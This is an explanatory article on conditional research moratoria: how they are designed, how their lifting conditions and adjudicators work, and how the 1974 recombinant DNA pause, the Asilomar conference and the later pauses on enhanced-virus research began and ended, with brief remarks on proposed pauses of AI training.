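# Pausing research until oversight exists: how conditional moratoria begin and end

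## What is a conditional moratorium?

A conditional moratorium is a halt to a defined kind of research, meant to last until a stated condition is met. Scientists, funders and governments have declared such halts since the 1970s. Some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material from different sources, joined in one molecule) stopped in 1974, and some influenza research stopped in 2012. For about two decades, people have also proposed a halt to solar geoengineering, which means reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth. The argument is usually that an activity may do serious harm, that nobody yet has the rules or staff to control it, and that it is growing fast enough that waiting makes control harder. Since 2023, some people have made this argument about training large AI systems.

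The word "moratorium" comes from Roman law, where an emperor could give a debtor more time to pay without cancelling the debt. The modern meaning retains part of this idea of postponement. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) places a moratorium between consent and prohibition, because the activity may later resume, resume under limits, or stop permanently. The paper compares twelve cases, from whaling to human cloning. No earlier study had drawn on more than two, so general claims about how moratoria work are based on few cases.

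### Bans, fixed terms and ordinary delays

A ban is permanent and a moratorium is temporary, but a document's label does not settle which one it is. In SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria* (2025), Josh Horton points out that a moratorium is a ban in practice if its lifting condition (what must be true before the paused work may resume) is so demanding or so vague that nobody could ever meet it. A group of academics proposed the International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering in 2022. Horton counts it as a ban because its proponents describe no way for it to end, although they say its duration would remain open to debate.

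Sometimes the vagueness is deliberate. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, Cook-Deegan distinguishes true moratoria from what he calls "a ban I don't want to call a ban". His example is Congress's restriction on federal funding for embryo research. The legislators behind it wanted it to last, and it was temporary only because the spending laws that contained it each covered a single year.

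Whether meeting the condition will satisfy a pause's supporters depends on why they support it. Some do not know how large a risk is and expect to find out. Others think the activity is wrong whatever the risk, and accept a pause because they lack the votes for a ban. Herzog and Parson observe that the second group usually needs the first as allies, so a pause may come with a scientific assessment that its strongest supporters do not intend to heed.

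A fixed-term pause is the limiting case of a conditional one, because its only condition is a date, which arrives whether or not anyone has used the time. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how influenza researchers promised in January 2012 to stop certain experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted a year because the questions it was meant to allow time for were still open after 60 days. The March 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to stop their largest training runs for at least six months also started from a length of time.

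Work can also stop through delay that nobody acknowledges as a moratorium. For several years before April 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops. Most observers called this a moratorium, but the EU's official position was that there had never been one, only prudent government following its normal assessment process. Herzog and Parson think nobody used the halt to resolve the dispute about risk partly because nobody acknowledged it as a deliberate suspension. They also give other reasons, including opponents' distrust of the expert body.

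### Some terms from the laboratory and from computing

Containment means the barriers that keep an organism inside the laboratory. They can be physical, such as controlled airflow and sealed cabinets, or biological, such as a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside. Laboratories need certificates for different levels of containment. Cook-Deegan mentions a laboratory at Harvard Medical School in the 1970s that never got its certificate for the second-highest level because its ventilation was insufficient.

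Containment stops an organism from escaping, but it doesn't stop the spread of knowledge that scientists publish. This is why there is a concept of dual-use research, which is work done for good reasons that somebody else could use to cause harm. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, reserves the phrase "dual-use research of concern" for work whose results others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel. Epstein treats creating viruses that could cause a pandemic as an especially high-consequence example, because the virus itself might also escape.

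Gain-of-function research is a looser term. In a question-and-answer sheet on its own pause, the U.S. Government (2014) defined gain of function as any modification of a biological agent that confers new or enhanced activity. That definition includes a lot of harmless biology. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* lists pest-resistant crops and the microbes that make human insulin. The disputes concern a small part of this research, experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or do more harm, and the term has this narrow sense in the cases that follow. Epstein says the ambiguity complicated American policy for a decade. The US policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for what it defines as "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance.

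In AI, a model is a program whose abilities come from a very large number of numerical settings. A training run is the long computation that finds those settings by working through data, or that later extends what the model can do. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability of its time, so the term applies to newer systems as capabilities advance. Computing power is one of the main inputs to training, alongside data and the design of the program. It comes from thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Outsiders can count chips and measure electricity use more easily than they can inspect ideas, which makes computing power an obvious basis for deciding which training may continue and which must stop.

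### The seven parts

Herzog and Parson treat three features as basic: what the moratorium covers, who adopts it and who must obey it, and how it ends. Following a pause from start to finish requires a finer division into seven parts.

| Part | What it settles | Example | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which work stops and which carries on | The halt on geoengineering that parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity invited countries to consider in 2010 spares small field experiments | SRM360 |
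| Trigger | What sets the pause off | Press reports of research on aborted fetuses led to street protests, and Congress halted such work in 1974 | Cook-Deegan |
| Whom it binds | Whose work has to stop | Russia went on dumping radioactive waste at sea during a moratorium that it had not joined | Herzog and Parson |
| Force | What holds people to it: a promise, money or law | Several American local governments halted recombinant DNA work by ordinance in the 1970s | Cook-Deegan |
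| Lifting condition | What must be true before work resumes | The Climate Overshoot Commission asked in 2023 for a strong scientific base and adequate governance | SRM360 |
| Adjudicator | Who decides that the condition holds | The influenza researchers who began the 2012 pause also declared it over | Epstein |
| Default | What happens if nobody decides | Limits on commercial whaling stay at zero until member states vote to change them | Herzog and Parson |

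A pause's force largely determines its coverage, the share of the relevant work that it reaches. A promise reaches the people who made it and anyone they can shame into joining. A funding pause, in which a government withholds public money, reaches only those who need the money. Cook-Deegan notes that while the US government refused to fund research on in vitro fertilisation, private centres carried on with clinical fees and donations, and officials lost their most direct means of influencing them. A law reaches everyone in its territory, but researchers can leave. In *Germline genome editing*, an article on heritable changes to human DNA, Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) use the term "bottom-of-the-barrel" problem for the drift of work to whichever country supervises it least.

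Legal force also affects how hard a pause is to undo. When Cook-Deegan wrote, the American committee that reviewed gene therapy had said it would not "at present" consider proposals for heritable changes, a position it could reverse by announcing a change of policy. Germany had made the same work a crime, so only its parliament could lift the ban.

The default deserves more attention than it gets, because the side it favours can win by doing nothing. The whaling moratorium stays in place unless the member states agree to change it, so its defenders need only block a vote. By contrast, a 1994 trade agreement suspended one type of legal complaint for only five years, and its members have had to renew the suspension repeatedly to keep it in force. Yet people who draft moratoria often leave parts of the design unspecified. Of the eighteen proposals for a climate-engineering moratorium that Herzog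 and Parson collected, many were ambiguous or incomplete, and most did not explain what good the moratorium would do.

### Five kinds of lifting condition

A date is the easiest condition to write. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council declared that there should be no clinical trials of animal cell therapies for five years. *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion* records the council's reasons, given in March 2005: nobody had adequately resolved the risk of passing animal viruses to patients and the wider community, and the research was too young to offer much benefit soon. Both reasons depended on evidence that might have taken more or less than five years to arrive, but the length of the moratorium was fixed in advance.

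A condition can instead require that a meeting or review take place. In 1974, Congress ordered a halt to research on living fetuses until a new national commission had made its recommendations to the responsible cabinet secretary. Anyone can check whether a commission has reported, but a report satisfies the condition whatever it contains.

A condition that a rule or a body must exist is more demanding, since someone has to write the rule and give it authority. In 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists called for a worldwide moratorium on clinical uses of heritable gene editing until an international framework set the terms for permitting it, as BioCentury's *Researchers call for global moratorium, not outright ban, on germline editing* (2019) reported. The Navajo Nation halted genetic research in 2002 partly because it had no policy on the subject. Conditions of this kind tend to include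 a qualifier, such as "adequate" governance, and someone then has to decide whether the governance meets it.

Evidence that the risk is low enough comes closer to what most people want to know. *Trust in Science* describes a case where such a condition worked. Airlines used to forbid passengers to use electronic devices during take-off and landing because the devices might interfere with the aircraft's systems. Manufacturers then ran tests in aircraft on the ground without passengers, and the evidence helped to end the ban. This worked because they could study the danger without exposing anyone to it. But a virologist who wants to know how dangerous an altered virus would be may have to make the virus, and for some AI systems the training run may be part of the hazard. In the letter that opened the 1974 pause, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked only for attempts to evaluate the hazards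 and "some resolution of the outstanding questions", without specifying how much evidence would be enough.

The last kind of condition is public agreement. In 2024 the European Commission's chief scientific advisers proposed an EU-wide moratorium on large-scale solar geoengineering that would end only with a scientific and political consensus. Kaan and colleagues object to the related phrase "broad societal consensus" because it implies that all of society can take part, although poverty and inequality exclude much of the world. Another obstacle is that people may not know a moratorium exists. *Perspectives on Genetic Research* surveyed 690 Navajo respondents while their leaders were considering whether to lift the 2002 moratorium, and 63% did not know about it.

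A fixed end date needs no interpretation, but it can pass while the research is still dangerous. Requiring evidence or public agreement addresses the reasons for stopping, though people can argue almost endlessly about whether either has been achieved.

### How one pause can combine them

Most real pauses mix these conditions, which can be misleading. The U.S. Government (2014) announced that its pause on funding for certain virus experiments would last until "a robust and broad deliberative process" had resulted in "the adoption of a new USG gain-of-function research policy". This wording appears to require a review, followed by a rule.

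The announcement also called for the advisory board on biosecurity to weigh risks against benefits and draft recommendations, and for the National Research Council to hold a conference where scientists could respond. The process therefore included evidence and a kind of public discussion, though the announcement referred to the life sciences community and not the public at large. The timetable allowed six months for the deliberations and three more for the policy.

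Only the review and the rule could end the pause. Officials could have met the condition with a policy that permitted every experiment, even if the assessment had found the risks high. The timetable was an estimate, and missing it had no consequence. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* pointed out that the moratorium as written would last until the executive branch adopted a policy, so by default the pause continued. The government itself judged whether the condition was met, since it would write the policy, adopt it and then declare the pause over. "Robust" and "broad" were not defined, so an outsider who thought the process was neither had no standard to appeal to. The head of a funding agency could also exempt any project that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

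### Who is in a position to judge?

Somebody has to judge whether the condition holds, and the people best able to do so are usually the researchers themselves. Many of them want to resume work, because their careers depend on it and they often sincerely believe it will save lives. They may still be right about the risk, but others have a reason to discount what they say. Herzog and Parson add that researchers may back a pause they don't think necessary if outsiders are alarmed enough, because a voluntary halt calms the public and helps the profession keep control. They judge that the influenza researchers' pause favoured the researchers' interests too much. Its controls looked so permissive that they increased opposition, although well-publicised laboratory accidents also contributed. The problem is at least as serious in AI, where many of the people who know a frontier model best work for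 the company training it.

The natural remedy is an independent body, but a body that does not yet exist cannot judge anything, including whether its own rules are ready. Somebody has to found, fund and staff it, and the experts it needs come from the field it will supervise. It may also have nothing to study. Herzog and Parson describe this circular problem in climate engineering, where nobody can say what rules are necessary without knowing the risks, and worry about the missing rules has slowed the research that would reveal those risks. A moratorium meant to manage risk therefore has to stop the dangerous work while allowing the work that measures the danger, which is easier when the two are different experiments.

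The oversight body must also continue to exist. In the late 1970s, American regulations allowed federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation only after review by an Ethics Advisory Board. The board ceased to exist in 1980 but the requirement remained in force, which, as Cook-Deegan recounts, effectively banned that funding.

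## How did the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA end?

The pause on recombinant DNA ended in February 1975, after seven months, when a conference made up mostly of molecular biologists voted to let most of the work go ahead under safeguards. Official American rules took almost sixteen months more, and some of the safeguards took even longer.

### A half-hour session and a letter

Biologists were worried about recombinant DNA before the 1974 pause. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can turn cells cancerous, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists objected, and Berg called the experiment off in early 1972. But the methods kept getting easier. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts how Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer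 of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) joined DNA from different plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria carry and exchange. By March 1973 they had got *E. coli* to copy the joined DNA.

Boyer described this work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a closed meeting where participants may not use what they hear without the speaker's permission. An audience member remarked that they could now put together any DNA they wanted (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). The two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, set aside half an hour the next morning to discuss the matter, but many people had already left by then. Those who remained agreed to write to the National Academy of Sciences to ask for an expert panel. Only a slim majority wanted to publicise the letter, and a later poll of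 all the participants gave the same result. The letter appeared in *Science* that September.

The Academy asked Berg to lead the panel, which met for one day in April 1974. By then John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into *E. coli*, so bacteria could evidently copy animal genes too. Other laboratories were asking for the plasmids, and Time's *Doomsday* reported that some of them planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up two years earlier. On the panel, David Baltimore and Richard Roblin were ready to urge a halt to a wide range of experiments, but some of the others thought a moratorium would infringe on scientists' right to design their own research.

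The outcome was *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), soon known as the Berg letter, which *Science* published on 26 July. Eleven scientists signed it, Cohen and Boyer among them. They asked colleagues everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself inside a cell.

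A much larger body of work joined ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. The signatories asked only that researchers weigh their plans for these experiments carefully, because animal DNA often contains sequences also found in tumour viruses. Peterson explains that the panel could not agree on anything stronger because the experiments varied so much in apparent risk.

The letter's signatories also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee. The committee would oversee experiments to measure the hazards, work out how to limit the spread of the new molecules, and write guidelines. Their second request was for an international meeting early in 1975.

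The halt was to last until the hazards had been "better evaluated or until adequate methods are developed" for preventing the molecules' spread. The "or" turned out to be important, because it meant the pause could end without anybody knowing how dangerous the work was, provided that people could contain the organisms. The signatories did not say who would decide when the condition had been met.

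The letter had no legal force, but Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, says that scientists universally observed the moratorium, and other histories agree. The signatories had arranged no inspections, so this can only mean that no violation came to light. Britain's Medical Research Council supported the moratorium by in effect banning the same experiments among the scientists it funded, and a company that sold the necessary enzymes shipped them with a notice that customers were not to use them for work the letter had named.

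### The vote at Asilomar

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Peterson counts 153 participants: 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. Deciding whether to end the pause became one of their main tasks.

The participants had very little evidence to go on. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now thought everyone should get on with their experiments. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, records him heckling that nobody could even measure the risks. Some participants would not call any experiment hazardous in case the moratorium became a permanent ban. Others expected governments to ban the research if scientists looked careless.

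Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment separately and matching the precautions to it. The participants no longer had to choose between stopping all the experiments and allowing all of them. Sydney Brenner of the Medical Research Council added the idea of weakening the bacteria and plasmids. He also made the organisers hold votes, which they had been avoiding because they did not know what the results would be.

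*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched each class of experiment to a level of physical containment. The riskier classes also needed weakened bacteria and vectors. A vector is the piece of DNA, often a plasmid, that carries a foreign gene into a cell.

| Risk class | Typical work | Laboratory | Bacteria and vectors |
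|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Existing ones |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes, if the result is unlikely to do more harm | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into tubes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing ones, until safer ones become available |
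| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses; uncharacterised DNA from warm-blooded animals | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure below that outside | Mostly weakened ones with little ability to multiply outside |
| High | Organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological disruption | Airlocks, showers, changes of clothing, treated exhaust air | Weakened ones that have passed rigorous tests |
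| Deferred | DNA from highly dangerous microbes, toxin genes, cultures above ten litres that make harmful products | No available facility was good enough | None available was good enough |

Some of the work that the Berg letter had stopped could now resume, but toxin genes stayed off limits. Researchers could make dangerous microbes resistant to more antibiotics, but only in moderate- or high-risk facilities. They could resume work on animal viruses in moderate-risk facilities with weakened bacteria, and could immediately insert purified fragments of harmless viral DNA into existing vectors.

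Work with ordinary animal DNA became more restricted after the pause than it had been during it. During the pause, a scientist who wanted to clone a mammal's genes only had to consider the risks carefully. Afterward, the same scientist needed a moderate-risk laboratory and bacteria that were still being developed. The participants reasoned that DNA from warm-blooded animals was the most likely to hide viruses that could infect people.

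The participants based their vote on adequate containment, one of the two alternative conditions set in 1974, and not on any finding that the work was safe. Berg and colleagues wrote that even the limited research done so far had shown how hard the hazards were to evaluate. For some experiments, the participants were counting on weakened bacteria that were still in development.

### Three dates

The voluntary pause ended on 27 February 1975, the last day of the conference and seven months after the Berg letter.

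The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which NIH had established the previous October, first met immediately afterwards. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who later served three terms on the committee, notes this in his foreword to the memoir of Fredrickson, who became NIH director in July 1975. The committee's first advice was to use the Asilomar recommendations until it had written something more specific.

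NIH (1976) released the guidelines on 23 June 1976, and they applied to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors from that day. This was almost sixteen months after the vote and twenty-three months after the letter. July appears in many accounts, probably because the official gazette did not print the guidelines until 7 July, as Singer notes.

So the pause ended before the oversight body had met or written any rules. But Peterson writes that experiments resumed after NIH adopted the guidelines in mid-1976, and describes scientists still observing the moratorium while NIH drafted them. The two dates probably refer to different kinds of work. A laboratory with moderate-risk facilities could begin work on purified, harmless viral fragments in the spring of 1975, while one that needed weakened bacteria had to wait, whatever the conference had decided.

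In the summer of 1975 the committee produced a draft that many biologists thought weaker than the Asilomar recommendations. Berg was among the critics, and 48 biologists at a workshop signed a protest. A new subcommittee wrote a stricter draft, and in December the full committee went through the competing versions item by item. Fredrickson then took the result to a second panel, whose twenty members included two students, two ethicists, a judge and a well-known critic of the research. He later recalled a warning that scientists were "close to mutiny" over the wait. Environmental groups meanwhile threatened to sue if NIH issued guidelines without a study of their environmental impact. Fredrickson issued the guidelines and published a draft of the study two months later.

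The Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* states that the Asilomar conference's recommendations would have allowed work under looser conditions than the final guidelines did.

### One experiment: the insulin gene

Several laboratories wanted to clone the insulin gene, which could let bacteria make the hormone for diabetics. A group at UCSF began with the rat gene.

In July 1974, researchers were asked to weigh experiments with uncharacterised rat DNA carefully. After February 1975, such experiments needed a moderate-risk laboratory and weakened bacteria. The 1976 guidelines turned these descriptions into codes. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every type of experiment received a physical level, from P1 for ordinary good practice to P4 for airlocks and showers, and a biological level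 from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which rarely settles in the human bowel. EK2 meant a strain altered so that only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, someone also had to feed the bacteria to animals to confirm that the strain was that weak.

Researchers needed NIH to certify that a vector was safe enough, and certification was slow. Participants at Asilomar expected weakened strains in the near future, and specialists at a workshop that December, more than nine months later, were still expecting them soon. In January 1977, almost two years after the vote, NIH had still not certified pBR322, the plasmid that the UCSF group had got from Boyer's laboratory.

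Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher in the group, used the plasmid anyway. According to Yi, Ullrich had heard that it was "approved" and did not realise that it also had to be "certified". He ran the cloning experiments from 16 January to 3 March 1977. The laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones, one of which proved to contain the insulin sequence, and eventually destroyed them. The group then published the result in *Science* as work done with a different plasmid, pMB9. NIH had certified pMB9 only three weeks before the experiment was complete, and some people came to suspect that the group had not done the work as described.

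NIH did not catch any of this. It had too few staff to check on laboratories and relied on the universities' own committees. Rumours reached the UCSF administration and then a reporter. The report to NIH on the premature use of pBR322 is dated 20 January 1978, almost a year after the laboratory noticed it. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory in this period wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

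The human gene was harder still, because cloning it from natural DNA required a P4 laboratory. Boyer, who had founded the company Genentech in 1976, avoided this requirement by having chemists build an artificial insulin gene. This was a gap in the guidelines' coverage, but a harmless one by the logic of the rules, which addressed the danger of unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA. A gene assembled from chemicals contained none. Genentech's scientists and their partners had bacteria making human insulin by September 1978. Yi argues that without Asilomar a different group might have done so first.

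### Cambridge decides for itself

Federal guidelines did not settle the matter for people living near the laboratories. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, was one of the cities that stopped some recombinant DNA work while they considered what to do. The city appointed an Experimentation Review Board of seven citizens from different neighbourhoods, a medical doctor, and the commissioner of health and hospitals. Extensive public hearings followed in 1977.

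The board could have recommended a ban, but Cambridge adopted an ordinance that let the research proceed with health monitoring and extra containment requirements for new laboratories. Other cities passed similar ordinances, most of which added to the NIH guidelines rather than replacing them. Congress enacted none of the controls proposed in the 1970s, but the Cambridge ordinance contradicts the claim in the National Library of Medicine's history that no state or local controls became law either.

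Cambridge is useful evidence because its reviewers, unlike the voters at Asilomar, had no research of their own to protect, yet they reached much the same conclusion. However, they had more time to deliberate and started from existing guidelines.

Local law also covered people whom NIH could not regulate. The original guidelines bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies later agreed to impose them on the scientists they funded, but private companies were still not covered. To reach them indirectly, the health secretary, Joseph Califano, told the Food and Drug Administration to announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines.

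### Relaxing the rules

NIH began to loosen the guidelines in late 1978. Scientists had reviewed the experiments done so far in a series of workshops in 1977 and 1978, and generally concluded that the feared super-pathogens would not appear. Researchers had also bred strains that could not live or reproduce outside a laboratory. And biologists had discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of higher organisms. Bacteria seemed unable to process introns, which suggested that an unmodified animal gene would not work in a bacterium.

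Nobody had reported an escape either, but the early work was done under containment, so it could not show what would happen without it. Better evidence came later. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had by then done hundreds of millions of experiments, many inconceivable in 1975, with no documented harm to public health. Biologists had also learned that species exchange DNA in nature, which removed much of the fear about crossing species barriers.

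The Asilomar rules hindered the research into actual risks that might have justified relaxing them sooner, which Fredrickson calls a paradox. Walters also blames the drafting of the 1976 guidelines, which allowed for amendment but included no clear process for it, so a proposal to revise them could look like an attempt to break them. By early 1979 Singer, who had been among the first to urge caution, was complaining that NIH was relaxing them too slowly. The process sped up in the early 1980s, and by about 1982 local institutions were handling what little oversight remained. Walters puts the total delay to research at two or three years at most.

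Whether that burden was justified depends on what people could have known at the time. Berg says that those who saw no risk have turned out to be right. Walters answers that nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm, and that the scientists knew from infectious microbes and tumour viruses how badly laboratory work could go wrong. This seems right, but it supports the decision to be careful more than the details of the rules. NIH could probably have been just as careful with less burden if it had set a timetable for reviewing them.

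### Scientists as judges of their own work

People who praise Asilomar usually say that scientists noticed a danger in their own research, stopped voluntarily, and gave the public honest rules. Critics answer that the same scientists decided what counted as a danger and when to resume.

The organisers chose the participants largely from people they knew. Berg collected recommendations from his committee and the chairs of the working groups, then circulated a list of about 150 names among the same people. The organisers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to the activist group Science for the People. He could not come and suggested a younger member instead, but the organisers declined because they wanted senior scientists. Ethan Signer of MIT proposed to talk about eugenics and who should control the direction of research, but he received no invitation.

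The participants' motives were also mixed. Cobb thinks they chose reform because they feared more severe federal regulation. Berg makes a similar point in defence of the conference, saying that the participants had a stake in seeing the science move forward and in not leaving the rules to others. They also preferred NIH as overseer to the agencies with real regulatory powers, even though NIH funded the research and wanted it to succeed.

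Berg's main reply is that the scientists raised the alarm against their own interests and then argued in front of the press. More than a tenth of the participants were journalists, who could report the quarrels as well as the conclusions if they stayed to the end and held their stories until then. The drafting of the guidelines is better evidence for Berg's view. When the committee produced a lax version, other scientists protested until it became stricter, which they would have had little reason to do if they wanted only to get back to work. But at Asilomar itself, everyone who had a say in whether the pause should end had a professional connection to the research. Fredrickson brought the public in afterwards, and from 1979 a third of the advisory committee's members were non-scientists.

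### What the agenda left out

Baltimore opened the conference by excluding two subjects, human genetic engineering and military use of the new techniques. One session covered legal and ethical questions, and a law professor told the audience that the courts could hold them liable for accidents. But the organisers confined the main debate to laboratory safety. Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist at Caltech, objected the same year, in remarks that Inf'OGM (2025) reprints, that the conference had not explicitly considered the wider social and ethical consequences of the research or where it might lead.

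Berg answered in 2004 that genetic screening, gene therapy and modified crops were still far off, while experiments that might make people ill were about to start. The organisers expected others to deal with the remaining issues as they became "imminent and estimable". This is a reasonable defence of leaving out the ethical questions, because a three-day meeting could not have settled the future of human heredity. Leaving them out also kept the condition for lifting the pause narrow enough for the participants to vote on.

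The defence is weaker on weapons. The organisers regarded the subject as closed because governments had recently signed a treaty banning biological weapons. But the Soviet Union had just begun a large secret programme, and Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Although the organisers had no way of knowing this, the danger already existed in 1975, and containment could not have stopped people who meant to cause harm.

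### The patent

In June 1974, a month before the Berg letter appeared, Cohen submitted an invention disclosure to Stanford's licensing office. That November, the university applied for a patent on the basic methods of gene cloning on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter. The application did not break the pause, which covered only certain experiments. But both men had called for the pause while standing to benefit, at least in reputation, from an exclusive claim on later work.

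Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, learned of the application when Stanford's lawyer asked them to sign away any claim to be inventors. Both refused. Morrow wrote to Berg in January 1975, a month before the conference. Cobb says Berg was horrified, and that if the news had come out, the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quick. Most participants at Asilomar did not know about the application. Helling asked Cohen about it there, but Cohen refused to discuss it.

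Cohen argued in his defence that Stanford had taken the initiative, that he would not profit personally, and that money from publicly funded research should go to a university before private companies. He later added that Stanford would require companies to follow the NIH guidelines as a condition of their licences. In August 1974, the manager of Stanford's licensing office privately conceded that the main safeguard was responsible conduct by scientists and that patents were secondary, and the breach at UCSF suggests that he was right. In November 1977, according to NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977), the government was still gathering views on what its policy on such patents should be.

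There is no sign that the patent changed the vote. The participants who knew least about it voted with the rest, and the final guidelines were stricter than someone hoping to license the patent had reason to want. The secrecy is harder to excuse, because the organisers were asking the public to trust their judgement about when to resume the research. Berg, who chaired the meeting, kept quiet about a financial interest that he knew would have damaged that trust.

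### The fiftieth anniversary

Berg doubted that the same approach would work again. In 2004 he argued that the 1975 conference had succeeded because the scientists acted before an organised opposition existed and because the question was about safety. The later disputes over stem cells, gene therapy and modified crops involved religious and ethical convictions and a great deal of money, and he expected a similar conference on them to end in acrimony.

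In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. The organisers had invited younger researchers, social scientists, activists and members of Indigenous groups. Even so, GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) publicised an open statement disputing the democratic legitimacy of anything the meeting might propose.

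The meeting reached no single conclusion. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025) describes three months of drafting afterwards, which produced 27 "entreaties", each supported by at least a tenth of the participants. One condemned biological weapons, the subject Baltimore had ruled out. Others dealt with artificial intelligence in biology and the release of engineered organisms into the environment.

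A tenth is a low threshold, and a document that meets it may represent only about thirty people. But the 2025 participants also had no pause to end. In 1975, scientists had paused a defined set of experiments and wanted to resume them, and a vote could settle the terms. The 2025 meeting had five broad themes and no such deadline. Its organisers had explicitly raised gain-of-function research on viruses, but Cobb reports that the participants barely discussed it.

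## How were the pauses on enhanced viruses lifted?

Some research on enhanced viruses has stopped three times since 2012. Influenza researchers began a voluntary pause in January 2012 and ended it themselves a year later. The US government stopped funding part of the work in October 2014 and started again in December 2017, once it had a new system for reviewing proposals. In May 2025 it suspended funding again until it could bring in a stricter policy. It issued that policy in July 2026, but the suspension stayed in place.

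### A 60-day pause that lasted a year

The 2012 pause followed experiments by two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin. Both altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 has killed roughly half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity urged the journals *Science* and *Nature* to omit key parts of the groups' papers, in case somebody used them to make a weapon. A month later, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers began their 60-day pause.

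*Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that 40 of the researchers ended the pause on 23 January 2013 with a letter in both journals. The signatories wrote that the pause had given them time to explain the research's public health benefits and the measures that protect staff and the public. It had also given organisations and governments time to review their policies. They considered these aims achieved in some countries and nearly achieved in others.

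These aims were easy to meet. The researchers could explain benefits and describe precautions without changing anyone's mind, and a government could review its policy and leave it unchanged. Nobody had to show that the benefits outweighed the risks. At least one of the people who ended the pause saw the problem partly as a failure of communication. Richard Webby, a signatory from St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis, told reporters that a major lesson was to discuss the importance of the research earlier.

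The dispute over publication had ended much sooner. In March 2012 the biosecurity board reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for publishing all of Kawaoka's paper, though 6 of its 18 members opposed publishing some details of Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by June, seven months before the pause on laboratory work ended.

### Who could restart in 2013

The signatories lifted the pause only for countries that had decided the conditions for this research, and asked colleagues elsewhere not to restart. They were not sure which countries were ready, but they named the Netherlands, China and, in principle, the European Union. Canada had decided to allow the work only at the highest level of containment. Japan and the United States were still reviewing their rules. Fouchier said the group had not waited for the United States because nobody knew how long its review would take.

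The American delay also affected laboratories abroad, because NIH paid for many H5N1 studies, including some of Fouchier's. He planned to resume the rest of his work within weeks, while Kawaoka had to wait for US agencies to finish their guidelines. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government released two policy documents covering H5N1 and other pathogens on 21 February, about a month after the letter.

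Lifting the pause country by country respected each government's right to set its own rules. It made less sense as protection against a pandemic, because a virus that escaped from a Dutch laboratory could spread to other countries.

In an editorial alongside the letter, *Nature*'s editors objected that the debate had been too narrow. They said that researchers and funders had dominated it, or appeared to, and that part of it had taken place in private. They wanted an independent analysis of risks and benefits, perhaps convened by the World Health Organization, and pointed to the formal methods the nuclear industry uses to quantify risk. But they credited the pause with closer scrutiny of the claimed health benefits and better explanations of laboratory precautions.

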